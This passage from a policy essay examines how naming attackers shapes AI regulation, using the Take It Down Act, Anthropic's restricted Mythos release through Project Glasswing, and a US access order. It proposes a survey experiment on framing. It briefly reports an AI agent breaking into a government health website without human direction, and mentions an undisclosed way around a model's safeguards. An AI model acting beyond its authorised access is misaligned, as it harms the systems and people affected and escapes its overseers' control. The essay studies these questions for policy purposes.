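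The first person convicted under the law was James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images, and had made abusive images using the faces of boys from his community. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*), so if one company had refused his requests, he could have tried many others. A local police department and a sheriff's office received the first reports and passed the case to the FBI.

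Strahler was sentenced to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Most of that must reflect his other crimes, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, since the new offence under the Take It Down Act carries two or three years. His campaign also began in December 2024, five months before the Act became law. Although the case is good evidence that police can stop a man like Strahler, it does little to show that they needed the Act to do it. Other cases may be harder, as experts told Michigan Public for *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) that prosecuting them is becoming more difficult.

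The duty to remove images took effect on 19 May 2026. That month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, reminded 15 large platforms of the rules and then warned 12 "nudify" sites, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026) says the 12 allegedly gave victims no way to request removal. The FTC told the sites its letters were not a formal finding that they had broken the law. By late September, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC was still collecting complaints from people whose requests had gone unanswered. Nobody has published figures on how many platforms comply.

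The law leaves some victims unprotected. It doesn't define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service notes that a court could decide that sending an image to one person doesn't count. A student who makes a fake nude of a classmate and emails it to a single friend might then go unpunished. Email services also have no duty to remove images. A court might also read the removal rules as covering only real images, because they don't mention fakes separately, though the law's definitions suggest that fakes are covered too.

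The companies whose software makes the fakes are mostly left out too, unless they also run a site that the removal rules cover. Minnesota tried to fill this gap by banning "nudification" technology itself, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, loathes such apps and thinks people should shun anyone who uses them, but considers Minnesota's law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Legislators who ban a tool have to define it in a way that doesn't also cover lawful software. Congress largely avoided this problem by punishing publication.

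### Defenders before attackers

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company decided not to release it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic instead gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks. It also warned that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely.

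This shifted the debate from whether a model was too dangerous to whether defenders could find flaws, repair them and install the repairs before attackers got a comparable model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have such a model within six to 12 months. Suppose that finding a flaw takes one month, writing and checking a repair takes three, and installing it in every hospital takes four. The hospitals would be protected from that flaw after eight months, which is soon enough if attackers get a comparable model after 12 months but too late if they get one after six. By June the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the hard part was now checking, reporting and repairing them.

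Outsiders could check the fear because it concerned particular abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding a flaw as a separate skill from building an exploit, a way of using the flaw to break in. On about 15 tests, mostly of exploit building, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. In three of ten attempts, it also completed one of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on a whole network, which no other model had done.

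The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, 21 prominent organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that much searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

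Epoch AI's distinction strengthens the case for restricting Mythos. If older models find flaws nearly as well, a hospital outside Project Glasswing can use one to search its own software, while attackers still lack the best model for building exploits. The hospital does lose some help in ruling out false alarms, because a working exploit confirms that a flaw is real. Attackers with little skill may also gain more from Mythos than its test scores indicate. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes someone who found that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models.

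It is unclear how long the head start lasted. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber seemed as good as Mythos in outside tests. Epoch AI thinks some similar claims about GPT-5.5 arose because testers used an early version of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic chose which defenders got access first, and many others with systems to protect were left out. Power, water and health care were poorly represented until June, when the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. That brought the total to roughly 200. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools. Even if only 200,000 do, about one in a thousand had access. In October the company opened a larger program with three levels of access for security professionals.

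Governments disagreed over who should get access to Mythos next. In the spring the White House opposed adding about 70 companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials reportedly doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them all, but an Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios's *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint". Britain was already testing the model when euro-area finance ministers met to discuss it, though The Next Web reported that the ministers' own governments could not use it.

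### Testing the pattern

One counterexample is a US government order of 12 June 2026, which told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and the publicly available Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic had to shut both models down for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and that officials had described a way around Fable 5's safeguards only verbally. When Anthropic reviewed a demonstration, it found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. This is the company's account, and the government may have known more. The government relaxed the controls about two weeks later, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government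 standoff* (2026).

The term "foreign national" covers billions of people, nearly all of them harmless. It doesn't specify their intentions or abilities, so it gave officials no reason to look for better evidence. The other cases fit the expected pattern to different degrees.

| Case | More specific evidence? | Remedy outside the model? | Existing agencies? | Wider support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
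| Bletchley Park summit | On biology | Hardly | Few | Among governments, not campaigners |
| Renamed British institute | Promised | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Take It Down Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Project Glasswing | Yes | Partly | Mostly companies | Disputed |
| Order on foreign nationals | No, by Anthropic's account | No | Yes | No sign of it |

The Take It Down Act passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2, but almost any bill with its advantages might have passed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk* names a Republican and a Democrat as its leading senators. American states had been passing laws against "revenge porn" for 12 years, so AI was a new reason to support an old cause. The bill also had sympathetic victims, including 15-year-old Elliston Berry, who attended the president's address to Congress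 as a guest of the first lady.

The public also seems willing to regulate AI without hearing about an attacker. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to rate different regulation designs from 1 to 7. Even the less popular options scored above 4, the midpoint, and political ideology made no difference to whether people wanted regulation. Naming attackers may matter more for agreement among legislators, who have to settle on one design, but five hand-picked cases can't establish that.

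### The costs

Harms that involve no attacker, such as bias and loss of control, can disappear from the discussion. The British institute, for example, dropped bias from its stated focus. The announcement of Project Glasswing was about hackers, and a plan built around hackers gives an AI company no reason to check what its own agents are doing. Ten weeks later, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare website without a hacker directing it.

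Naming foreign states can also speed up the competition that makes AI more dangerous. In the same announcement that listed four hostile countries, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that China must hurry, and American officials could then cite this as proof that they were right. Both sides would have less time to test their models. Participants at the Bletchley Park summit avoided this problem by not discussing states, but that meant ignoring some of the most capable attackers.

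Governments seldom name themselves as possible attackers. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, had access to Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. A model that finds flaws for repair can also find them for espionage. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the American military use its software without conditions, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The government had also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. By late April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House was working on a way around that label so that agencies could use Mythos, the company's most powerful model. The discussion about attackers did not cover what the military might do with it.

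### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No one appears to have published a survey experiment that keeps the harm the same and varies only whether a person or an AI system is responsible. In its September poll on a similar subject, Quinnipiac asked people which danger concerned them more, not how hearing about one would change the policies they support.

The closest experiment suggests that naming human culprits can turn people against the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who learned how campaigns use AI to deceive voters became more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. In one of the studies, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats who had not read about the deception already supported a stop. The increase counts against the idea that naming attackers leads people to remedies that don't restrict AI itself.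 However, the experiment had no group that read about rogue AI, and reading about that might have raised support for a ban even more.

A better test would give everyone the same short news report, in which a hospital's computers fail for three days and four patients die. Only the cause would differ between five randomly chosen groups:

- a criminal gang using AI
- a criminal gang without AI
- a foreign intelligence service using AI
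- the reader's own government, whose AI cyber weapon spread by mistake
- an AI agent that a company had given an unrelated task

Each person would then divide $100 million among police work, hospital security, limits on who may use powerful models, tests of whether AI systems stay under control, and checks for bias. If the groups that read about gangs gave less to control tests and bias checks than the group that read about the agent, naming an attacker would have reduced support for those measures, as critics fear. The researchers should also ask how sure people would need to be of the danger before supporting each measure, to test whether a named attacker makes them demand better evidence.

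If a report said that the agent "wanted" to attack the hospital, readers might respond to that word instead of to the cause of the attack. It would be safer to list the commands the agent ran. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes surveys designed to study human-like descriptions of AI, with questions about loss of control and who is responsible for harm.

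The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose about half of each group supports limits on powerful models, and the researchers want to detect a difference of five percentage points between two groups. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,568 people,

or about 7,840 in all, and more if the researchers compare every pair of groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that across their three studies of headlines, so the cost isn't prohibitive. Legislators and their staff would be more informative subjects than voters, but there are far fewer of them, and a study of a few hundred could detect only much larger differences.
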